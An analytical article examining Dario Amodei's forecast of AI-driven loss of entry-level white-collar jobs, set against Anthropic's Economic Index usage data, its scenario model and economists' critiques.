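# Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs and Anthropic's own data on AI use

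## What did Amodei predict, and has he changed his mind?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He oversaw research at OpenAI before he and six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

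Anthropic also publishes recurring reports on how people use Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index. Since February 2025, these reports have sorted anonymised conversations into augmentation, in which a person and the AI work on a task together, and automation, in which the person asks the AI to complete the task and adds little or nothing. Critics of Amodei's warning cite the large share of augmentation, and defenders cite the growth of automation. The relevance of either figure depends on exactly what Amodei forecast, and he has since stated the forecast in several ways.

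### The Axios interview

Axios published the forecast on 28 May 2025 in its *Behind the Curtain* column, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". The word "bloodbath" appears in the headline and the reporters' own prose but in none of Amodei's quoted sentences, although it has become associated with him. The reporters also paraphrased both numbers. The closest direct quote comes from his description of a possible future in which the economy grows at 10% a year, cancer is cured, and "20% of people don't have jobs".

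The article combines two claims. The first is that AI could wipe out half of the entry-level jobs in technology, finance, law, consulting and other white-collar professions, and the second is that unemployment across the whole economy could reach 10–20%. Both cover a period ending in May 2030. Amodei attached no probability to either claim and gave no statistical definition of "entry-level". In a CNN interview the same month as the article, which KRDO carried, he named the tasks he had in mind, which were summarising documents, turning a set of sources into a report and writing computer code. He thought AI could do these about as well as "a smart college student".

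Axios described a feared sequence in which companies first stop creating new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff with agents (AI systems that carry out work on their own). In that sequence, hiring would fall well before any wave of layoffs.

The same article reported Anthropic's finding that people were using AI mainly for augmentation. So the evidence critics later cited against the warning was already available when Amodei gave it. He expected use within companies to tip towards automation in "a couple of years or less", which means by about mid-2027.

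Amodei's proposals were modest compared with his forecast. The first was to warn people, partly through the Economic Index, and he hoped other AI companies would publish similar data. He also suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% rate. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined AI developers, chip makers and the firms building on them taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on all of that would raise $90 billion a year, so it would take about eleven years to raise $1 trillion.

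### How many people the numbers imply

Amodei gave no head counts, so any estimate of the number of people affected rests on assumptions. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, is a round 170 million, about 7 million people were unemployed that month. The forecast rate of 10% to 20% would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, or roughly 10 to 27 million more than in June.

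The table shows how much of that would come from losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs. "Entry-level white-collar" is not a standard statistical category, so the table uses several estimates of the number of these jobs. It also assumes that each lost job adds one unemployed person.

| Assumed entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs lost if half go | Unemployment rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
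| 10 million | 5 million | 7.1% |
| 20 million | 10 million | 10.1% |
| 30 million | 15 million | 13.0% |
| 54 million | 27 million | 20.1% |

Twenty million would be about one American job in eight. That is a broad but not absurd count of "entry-level white-collar jobs", and losing half of them would be just enough to bring unemployment to the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching the top of the range, 20%, through these losses alone would require a third of all US employment to count as entry-level white-collar work. Unemployment that high would therefore require heavy losses among experienced staff or in other occupations, or a slump in spending that spreads the job losses.

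The one-for-one assumption also favors the forecast, because some people who lose a junior post would find other work and others would stop looking, and official statistics count neither group as unemployed. Half of these jobs could vanish while unemployment stayed below 10%, so the two claims need to be judged separately.

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy, and only the extreme one comes near the 10% growth that Amodei had described to Axios. Brown (2026) reported the scenarios for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy*. Output starts at about $31 trillion in January 2026. By January 2030, it reaches $33.6 trillion with no AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, where it grows by a little over 9% a year.

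### From "wipe out" to "disrupt"

Amodei repeated the warning on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. CBS News again paraphrased the main claim, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and make unemployment spike within five years, but this time gave no figure for unemployment. Amodei himself said he worried that the effect would be "broad" and would come faster than with earlier technologies. He also said he was describing what would happen "without intervention", a condition the Axios article had left implicit.

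Amodei explained his reasoning most fully in the January essay. He repeated his prediction that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in one to five years, and complained that some readers had missed the time range. He had not meant that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably was not.

Amodei then gave four reasons to expect worse than past technologies had brought:

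- AI is improving faster than workers and labour markets can adjust.
- It covers a wide range of mental work. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could normally try another, but not if all of them shrink together.
- It is climbing from weak performance to strong across many fields at once. It may therefore hit people of lower cognitive ability whatever their trade, and retraining does little about that.
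- Developers find the tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them, which closes the gaps where human work would otherwise survive.

He summed this up by calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Earlier machines replaced particular jobs and people moved to new ones, but a general substitute could do the new jobs too.

Amodei's wording was also looser in the same essay. Where Axios had written "wipe out", he now wrote "displace" in one place and "disrupt" in others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a preview of the essay, highlighted a sentence with "disrupt". A disrupted job may still exist in altered form, so this version of the prediction is easier to satisfy. The deadline also became less clear, because "1–5 years" counted from January 2026 would run to January 2031, and he did not say whether he was counting from the new date. May 2030 remains the fair test because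 the original claim implies that date.

On 5 May 2026, Amodei seemed to take the opposite view while on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) quoted him as saying that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, and that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". In the rest of the headline, Fortune said he was changing the narrative.

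But Amodei had already worked through the same argument in January, using farm machinery as the example, and had written that he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. In May, at a press briefing on financial services, he left out the bet but kept one of his reasons for it, warning that AI's speed could strain the economy and cause a "big disruption". This looks much more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind.

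In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said that Anthropic works with customers to find uses for AI that keep their existing staff. He also saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss whatever anyone did, perhaps because such loss is intrinsic to a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly. A footnote refers to the January essay for why the usual adjustment, including the expanding 10%, may be overwhelmed.

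Between January and June, Amodei did change which kind of harm he emphasized. In January he was most certain about a short-term shock of unprecedented size, and allowed that the labour market might eventually adapt. By June he was mainly concerned about lasting loss.

The June essay repeats neither of Amodei's figures. He gave the 10–20% unemployment range in interviews in May 2025, and the January essay doesn't repeat it either. (The "10–20%" in that essay refers to annual economic growth.) The claim about half of entry-level jobs last appeared in January 2026. Amodei did not retract either figure in any of these statements, and he did not defend them when Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had not materially raised unemployment.

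### Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States alongside the June essay. The framework is the closest thing to an official company position on Amodei's forecast, but it contains no forecast of its own. Anthropic wrote that it could not know which future would unfold, and instead matched policies to three levels of unemployment.

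When unemployment is around 5%, the rate looks normal, but workers are changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic's main proposal in this case is a capital account for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. It would add wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, along with training grants and tax credits for firms that redeploy staff. Anthropic acknowledged that wage insurance did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany.

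If unemployment reached around 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, Anthropic's priority would be longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, plus monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job. At that level, Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. The rules would have to bind every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

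The last level is unemployment above historical peaks. Anthropic put no number on this and said it was not ready to advocate specific policies. The candidates it listed include universal basic income, public funds that own stakes in AI, higher capital gains tax, and a levy on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. The levy is the token tax of May 2025, now reserved for the worst case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the proposals, Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

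### Slowing down

Amodei has changed his view of what to do about AI more than his view of the problem. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he told Axios in 2025; people could only steer it. In January 2026 he still called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking the industry to slow down, but for reasons unrelated to jobs. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes him as wanting an extra year or two for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably behave as intended.

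Amodei added jobs to that argument in his most recent remarks, which several outlets reported briefly on 7 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that employment risks may constrain how fast the United States deploys AI. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reported a stronger version in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), in which he says that deployment may need to slow because of those risks.

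He still opposes a pause by the American industry alone. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a halt to frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. 格隆汇 added that he considered such an agreement extremely unlikely but worth trying for. None of the three reports mentions the loss of half of entry-level jobs, an unemployment rate, or a threshold for slowing deployment. Anthropic's framework had reserved slowing deployment for unemployment of about 10%.

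## What does the Economic Index measure, and what has it found?

The usage figures in the Economic Index record what people ask Claude to do and how closely they work with it. They do not count jobs. Anthropic has published six main reports since February 2025, the latest in June 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

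Anthropic bases the Index on samples of Claude use. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Troy, 2025), used over four million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat application. The January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) used a million chat conversations and a million records of API traffic, which comes from software that businesses and developers build on Claude, both from one week in November 2025. The chat sample covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals. Anthropic began sampling conversations every day with the June 2026 report.

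Claude then reads each anonymised transcript and answers a fixed set of questions about it. The researchers work with totals and leave out any task that appears fewer than 15 times. When Anthropic added new questions in January 2026, it compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had sent in as feedback. It called the resulting measures "directionally accurate" and warned against treating them as exact.

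Next, Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of occupations and their tasks. In November 2025, the most common match in chat was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. Claude bases the match on the request, not the person's occupation, so a hobbyist who asks for help with a broken program is counted under a programmer's task. Anthropic also uses these matches to calculate observed exposure, its measure of how much of an occupation's work already appears in Claude's records.

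In the first report, about 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Anthropic (2026) put the figure at about 49% in March, but that number pools every sample to date, so it cannot fall as samples are added.

Last, Claude sorts each conversation by how the person took part. There are five patterns, and the first two count as automation:

- In a directive conversation, the person hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. "Translate this document" is an example.
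- In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the person reports back on the result, for instance by pasting in an error message.
- In task iteration, the person and Claude work on something together, such as a cover letter that they revise paragraph by paragraph.
- In learning, the person asks for information or an explanation, such as how a mortgage works.
- In validation, the person asks for feedback on their own work, such as a finished essay.

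Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates a feedback loop with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, but in the January report, "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" were among the words most typical of task iteration. The classification can greatly affect the share of use counted as automation. In April 2025, feedback loops made up 21% of coding conversations in chat, and counting them as augmentation instead would have cut the automation share of coding conversations in chat from 49% to about 28%.

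The five labels don't show whether a conversation was for paid work. In November 2025, 46% of chat conversations were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were coursework, so a request for a birthday poem can raise the automation share. Automation also differs from autonomy, which Anthropic measures separately. For example, translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The automation label also covers failed attempts. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the chat conversations in that sample and 49% of the API records.

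### The split in each report

The table also includes an April 2025 study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some rows add up to less than 100% because a few conversations fit none of the five patterns.

| Published | Sample | Product | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 – January 2025 | Chat | 57% | 43% |
| April 2025 | 6–13 April 2025 | Chat, coding only | 51% | 49% |
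| April 2025 | 6–13 April 2025 | Claude Code | 21% | 79% |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Chat | 47% | 49% |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | API | 12% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Chat | 52% | 45% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | API | at most 25% | about 75% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Chat | 53% | 44% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | API, including Claude Code | up slightly | down sharply |

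The main text of the June 2026 report gives no overall split. The February 2026 chat figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which summarizes the March report. PPC Land also gives 53% for augmentation.

In chat, the automation share rose and then fell. Anthropic later restated the first split as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, which is the better starting point because it allows for conversations that fit no pattern. Automation rose from 41% to 49% by August 2025, then fell to 45% in November and 44% in February 2026. Directive conversations drove the rise. Their share grew from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%.

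When automation first overtook augmentation, Anthropic (2025) suggested that users' confidence in AI was growing rapidly. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) offered two explanations with different consequences for workers. If better models were completing more tasks unaided, people who did those tasks for a living faced a greater risk of displacement. If users were learning how to delegate, the workers quickest to adapt might see more demand for their skills and higher pay.

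The reversal three months later weakens the idea that people were simply coming to trust Claude more. Anthropic said new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier chats, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because the November share remained above the first measurement. After another small fall in February, the evidence for a trend in chat is a gap of about three points.

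Some of the movement may come from the classifier, because Claude does the sorting and Anthropic has changed which version it uses. Appel and colleagues got 49% automation for August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, but 45% when they ran the same data through the older Sonnet 3.7. That difference is half of the apparent rise since the first report. It is also as large as the fall that followed, which coincided with another change of classifier. Directive use still rose significantly on the older version, and across many occupations, so the increase was probably real but smaller than in the headline figures.

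Programmers moving from chat to Claude Code may also have contributed to the fall, but only slightly. In the April 2025 study, coding chats were about seven percentage points more automated than other chats, so losing them would lower the average. But coding's share of chat dropped only from about 37% to 34% between August and November. With a seven-point gap, that accounts for about 0.2 points of the four-point fall.

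Experience doesn't seem to make people automate more either. In March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users iterated more and made fewer directive requests, which Anthropic acknowledged went against its earlier hypothesis that sophisticated users would automate more. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after controls for task, model, country and other factors. The comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, and early adopters may differ from later ones in ways the controls miss.

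### What the API figures cover

The API shares are much higher, but each API record contains only a single prompt and its response, because Anthropic receives API requests with nothing linking them to earlier exchanges. A developer who corrects Claude five times can therefore produce several records that each look like a one-off instruction. This probably inflates the API's automation share compared with chat, where Claude can read the whole conversation.

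The Index also covers only part of Claude's use. In September 2025, Anthropic drew its API sample from customers who accounted for about half of its direct API usage. Direct usage excludes businesses that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, according to a footnote in the March 2026 report.

That report is hard to interpret on this point. Anthropic wrote that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" since November while augmentation had increased only slightly. If both descriptions are right, many more records than before must have fitted neither category. Claude Code may be part of the reason, because it had grown to a large share of the sample and splits a coding job into many small API calls, each of which Anthropic labels as a separate task. Anthropic also described coding as moving from augmentation in chat to "more automated workflows" in the API. That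 could still be true of the coding work that moved, but the API average does not show it.

### Why the mix of products matters

Suppose 45% of chat use and 75% of API traffic is automated, as in the January 2026 report. If the API accounts for a fifth of all traffic, the overall automation share is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 75% = 51%. If the API accounts for three fifths, the overall share rises to 63%, even though the share within each product stays the same.

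The overall share of automated use can rise even if the share falls in both chat and the API. If it fell to 44% in chat and 70% in the API while the API grew from a fifth of traffic to three fifths, the overall share would rise from 51% to about 60%. A falling share in chat could therefore coincide with more automation across all use of Claude. Coding has been moving from chat toward the API, which would have this effect. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in chat.

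The Index's samples can't show what happened overall. Anthropic takes a million records from each product regardless of its traffic, so pooling them would give a figure of 60% for November 2025 that results from the sampling design. The records also aren't comparable units, because a chat with 13 rounds counts once and a single Claude Code job can count many times.

These shares also don't show whether the number of automated chats rose or fell. If the total number of chats had doubled between August and November 2025, the number of automated chats would have risen by about 84% even as their share fell from 49% to 45%.

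### Claude Code compared with chat

Anthropic has twice compared Claude Code directly with chat. Its April 2025 study of 500,000 coding interactions classified 79% of those in Claude Code as automation, against 49% of those in chat (Anthropic, 2025). Directive use was higher in Claude Code (44% against 28%), but so were feedback loops (36% against 21%), in which a person still sends back errors or checks results. Anthropic conceded that agents blur the line between automation and augmentation, and that its categories would probably need extending.

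The June 2026 report used a different measure, a scale from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product for long-running tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from differences in what they were making. Programmers choosing stronger models doesn't fully explain the gap, because Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead among conversations that used the Sonnet model.

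The average gap of 0.37 is modest on a scale that spans four points, but the gap looks much larger in some cases. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

This is good evidence that people delegate differently in different products, even when the output is the same. It is weaker evidence that the product causes the difference, because someone who wants to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason. The difference is also a reason not to assume that people use agents the way they use chat. Judging by the blog posts, someone who moves from chat to an agent may go from guiding each draft to reading the finished piece.

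### What users expect

The June 2026 report also contained the first results from a survey Anthropic launched in April. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of their sessions, using up to 20 sessions per person and excluding anyone with fewer than five.

People who delegated more to Claude, measured by the automated share of their sessions, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact at work over the next year. The effects were largest for pay and finding a job. They were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable. The results barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, but it could not rule out that people who were already enthusiastic about AI delegate more.

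Respondents were much more pessimistic about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, whereas 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own. People in their first year of work estimated the share of their tasks that AI could already do at about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years' experience did. The more experienced group tended to stress that AI lacks judgement and relationships.

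The survey sample is far from representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and 23% were managers, against 7% of US employment. Only 12% were women. The survey also reaches only Claude account holders, so it would miss a clerk whose employer automates invoices through the API. That clerk could have a very different view of delegation from the manager who set the system up.

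### What the Index cannot see

The Index covers only Claude, so it doesn't measure what the same people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other AI products. Its main chat series also contains little data on office workers who get Claude through their employers, because the chat samples have left out the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff. The API samples do cover businesses, but not those that use Claude through other companies' clouds.

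The Index also covers only what happens within a conversation. Anthropic can count how often Claude drafts a report, but it can't tell whether anyone used the draft, how long they spent correcting it, or whether a person would otherwise have written it. In the January 2026 report's example, Claude probably replaces a clerk's typing when it enters data, but a conversation that matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture may not reduce the time the teacher spends lecturing.

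The Economic Index does not measure hours, headcount or hiring. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists therefore had to interview people at 58 companies to learn about staffing. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and a vacancy that a firm never advertises does not appear in conversation logs.

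## Do the augmentation figures undercut the warning?

Critics who cite the Economic Index against Amodei rely on two premises:

1. If AI were replacing workers, people would mostly use it to do tasks without them.
2. Most people who chat with Claude work on the task together with it.

They conclude that AI is not replacing workers, so the warning lacks support.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* made the argument when Anthropic published its January 2026 Index report. The article set the 52% augmentation share beside Amodei's forecast and reported that AI was "mostly helping" people do their jobs. It described the figure as 52% of "work", although fewer than half of the sampled chats were for work.

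The second premise holds only for chat, and not in every sample. In August 2025, automation led augmentation in chat by 49% to 47%, but augmentation was ahead again by November. By the critics' reasoning, the warning had support in August and lost it by November, even if nobody's job had changed in between. About three quarters of API traffic was automated in both months.

Lichtenberg made a stronger case in July 2026, using an essay by Anthropic's Peter McCrory. McCrory pointed out that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task, and that people with more expertise in a field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. This is evidence against the idea that AI is already a "general labor substitute", because a substitute would not need an expert working with it. But it is less reassuring for beginners than for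 experienced staff, since a firm that needs senior lawyers to check Claude's drafts may no longer need junior lawyers to write them.

### The defenders' reply

Amodei had answered this argument before most critics made it. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as fearing that entry-level tasks would be "first augmented, but before long replaced by AI systems". If that order is right, a high augmentation share is to be expected early on. The reply is fair, but it also means that the same figures cannot count in his favor. They would start to count against him if use within companies had still not shifted towards automation by about mid-2027, the date implied by his Axios interview.

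The Index does not support a bolder reply, that the tipping already happened around October 2025. *AI Crossed From "Helper" to "Replacement" Last Quarter*, an unsigned article from Live in the Future, claims that business use of the API went from mostly augmentation to mostly automation around then. But automation already dominated API traffic in Anthropic's first sample, from August 2025, and its share has since fallen in both the API and chat.

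Defenders of the warning can therefore point to a high level of automation in business use, but not to a rising share within either product. Even the high level doesn't show that AI is replacing workers, because a company that has Claude label every incoming email, for example, may be automating work it never paid anyone to do.

The same article makes a better point about augmentation. If one person with AI can produce what a team used to produce, the rest of the team is redundant, however closely that person works with the AI. That is true if the amount of work stays fixed, and the main disagreement is about whether it does.

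### From type of use to number of jobs

Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce A times as much, and competition cuts the price of the work to 1/A of what it was. Customers respond by buying more. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, e. When e is 2, for example, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2%. Sales then grow by a factor of A^e, while each worker produces A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

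A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

Suppose 100 paralegals each review ten contracts a week, 1,000 in all. With AI as an assistant, each reviews 15, so A is 1.5 and the price of a review falls by a third. If e is 0.5, clients ask for about 1,225 reviews, which 82 paralegals can do, so jobs fall by 18%. If e is 2, clients ask for 2,250 reviews, which take 150 paralegals, so jobs rise by 50%. The Index would classify all of this use as augmentation in both cases, because a paralegal takes part in every review.

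The formula works the same way for partial automation. If AI does 90% of a job and people spend all their time on the remaining 10%, each person can finish ten times as much, so A is 10.

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | Change in jobs if A = 1.5 | Change in jobs if A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | −33% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −68% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | +50% | +900% |

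The last figure is unrealistic because it requires customers to buy a hundred times as much. But it shows that automating most of a job can in principle add jobs, just as augmentation can remove them. Whether employment rises or falls depends on whether e is above or below 1, and conversation records contain no information about e.

The case where e is above 1 is the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. As Lichtenberg explained in May 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo applies the idea to jobs: if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal services get cheaper, people buy more of them, and the profession grows. Amodei's remark that the last 10% of a job expands was a version of this. He paired it with Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slowest part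 of a system limits its speed. If AI does nine tenths of a job almost instantly, the human tenth determines how long the job takes, which makes the people who do it more valuable.

The calculation assumes that AI costs nothing, that the quality of the work stays the same, that e is the same at every price, and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If the law firms instead kept the saving as profit, clients would have no reason to order more reviews, and a third of the paralegals would lose their jobs whatever the value of e.

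The reassuring case depends on each extra sale still needing a little human work, as it does when 90% of the work is automated. At 100%, no amount of extra demand would create jobs in that occupation. Displaced workers would then depend on new kinds of work, which Amodei claims a general substitute for human labor could also do.

Speed is a problem even when e is high. The firms can cut staff as soon as each paralegal reviews 15 contracts, but clients need time to notice lower prices and find uses for more reviews. Until they do, the original 1,000 contracts need only 67 people, so the same technology could cut the 100 jobs to 67 and later raise them to 150. If AI keeps improving faster than demand responds, the recovery may be repeatedly delayed. Amodei made this caveat himself in May.

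A growing profession can also lose entry-level jobs. Lichtenberg gave the example of a law firm whose partners gain from higher demand while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do. If AI does the nine tenths of the work that junior staff do now and senior staff do the rest, the number of lawyers could grow, as Jevons's reasoning implies, while entry-level jobs decline, as Amodei warned.

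The augmentation share shows that people still take part in much of the work Claude is used for, which is a reason to doubt that AI is already doing whole jobs. Estimating the effect on the number of jobs requires a model that includes demand, adoption and the time people need to find new work.

### Anthropic's scenario model

Anthropic published such a model in September 2026, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). McCrory is one of the five authors. The paper separates American knowledge workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up about 62% of employment, from all other workers. In the model, AI does not directly affect the work of the second group.

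The model first multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it for them. This gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, which is about 1.4% in mid-2026 under the model's starting values. The number of knowledge workers firms still want then depends on this share, how much more productive AI makes each task, how much of the use is automation, and how many new human tasks appear for each one automated. Workers who are no longer wanted must look for other jobs, mostly outside knowledge work, and unemployment rises if they lose their jobs faster than new employers hire them.

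| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
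| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The outcomes are for January 2030, four months before Amodei's deadline. Only the extreme scenario reaches his range of 10–20%, and only the lower part of it. Reaching it requires the share of work done with AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

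The Index informs the model's automation share. Korinek and colleagues chose 50% because it resembles chat today, and 90% to represent a world in which people mostly use agents. No product in the Index has reached 90%. With the other inputs kept at their extreme values, the paper's formula gives an eventual fall in knowledge jobs of 23% at the 90% share, and about 7% even if all use is augmentation.

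Augmentation reduces employment in knowledge jobs here because the paper assumes that demand for a task responds weakly to its price, with an elasticity of 0.5, the same value as in the example where the number of paralegals falls from 100 to 82. The paper acknowledges that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and with a value above 1, augmentation would draw workers into knowledge jobs instead.

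The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main version, knowledge workers' pay moves half of the remaining way each year toward the level at which everyone would have a job. If pay hardly moves, unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 15.2%. If it adjusts at once, unemployment is only 3.1%, but knowledge workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore not prove that office workers were unharmed.

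Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs is harder to test, because the model does not separate junior staff from senior. In a labour force of 170 million, the substantial scenario removes about 4 million knowledge jobs. Even if all of them were entry-level, that would be less than half of the 10 million in the smallest entry-level count considered earlier. The extreme scenario removes about 22 million, enough to eliminate half of a much larger entry-level group if the losses fell mainly on junior staff.

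Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario and write that none of the three can yet be ruled out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI. Among the 3,259 who answered every question needed for the model, the typical answers imply 4.6% unemployment in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario. According to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model, about one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. The survey measures opinion, and most respondents have no special knowledge of where AI is going.

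### How plausible is the extreme scenario?

The extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges. The model includes the effects of such self-improvement in its assumed productivity gains, without determining whether it will happen.

Self-improving AI would not be enough without faster adoption. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for only a fifth of those, it would do 10% of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to keep improving very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume. She also cited figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by just 0.4 percentage points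 in August, to 56.1%.

Some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, and more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

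One of the reviewers, Ben Moll, has also rejected forecasts of double-digit growth in an essay with Alex Imas. According to Nolan, Moll thinks five things would all have to go right:

- automation spreading far faster than it ever has
- people continuing to spend on whatever AI makes cheap
- enough demand for all the new output
- no major AI-related cyber incidents that damage trust and investment
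- AI automating its own research

These are good reasons to doubt 15% growth, the rate the extreme scenario reaches by 2030, but weaker reasons to doubt job losses, because two of the conditions concern demand. If people don't buy the extra output, growth will be lower and firms will also need fewer workers.

The model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out the danger that laid-off workers spend less, which can lead other firms to lay off staff. Including this would raise unemployment in the model. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which could close off the manual jobs that displaced office workers move into, and any government response, which could lower unemployment.

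Workers can also lose out without a boom. One variant combines the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and makes new capital scarce. GDP ends up 7.2% above its path without AI, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP on that path.

### Critics who don't rely on the Index

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, doubts the forecast. MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn't convinced by Anthropic CEO's warning* (2026) records his April interview with Business Insider. According to Kashmir Reader's summary, he believes that such forecasts may underestimate the complexity of many office roles, and that technologists are prone to "motivated reasoning" about their own models. The modest scenario's effect on GDP is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's own published estimate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has urged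 the public to listen to economists rather than AI executives. But Anthropic's own economists have now published scenarios with unemployment from 3.9% to 11.9%, so that advice doesn't settle much.

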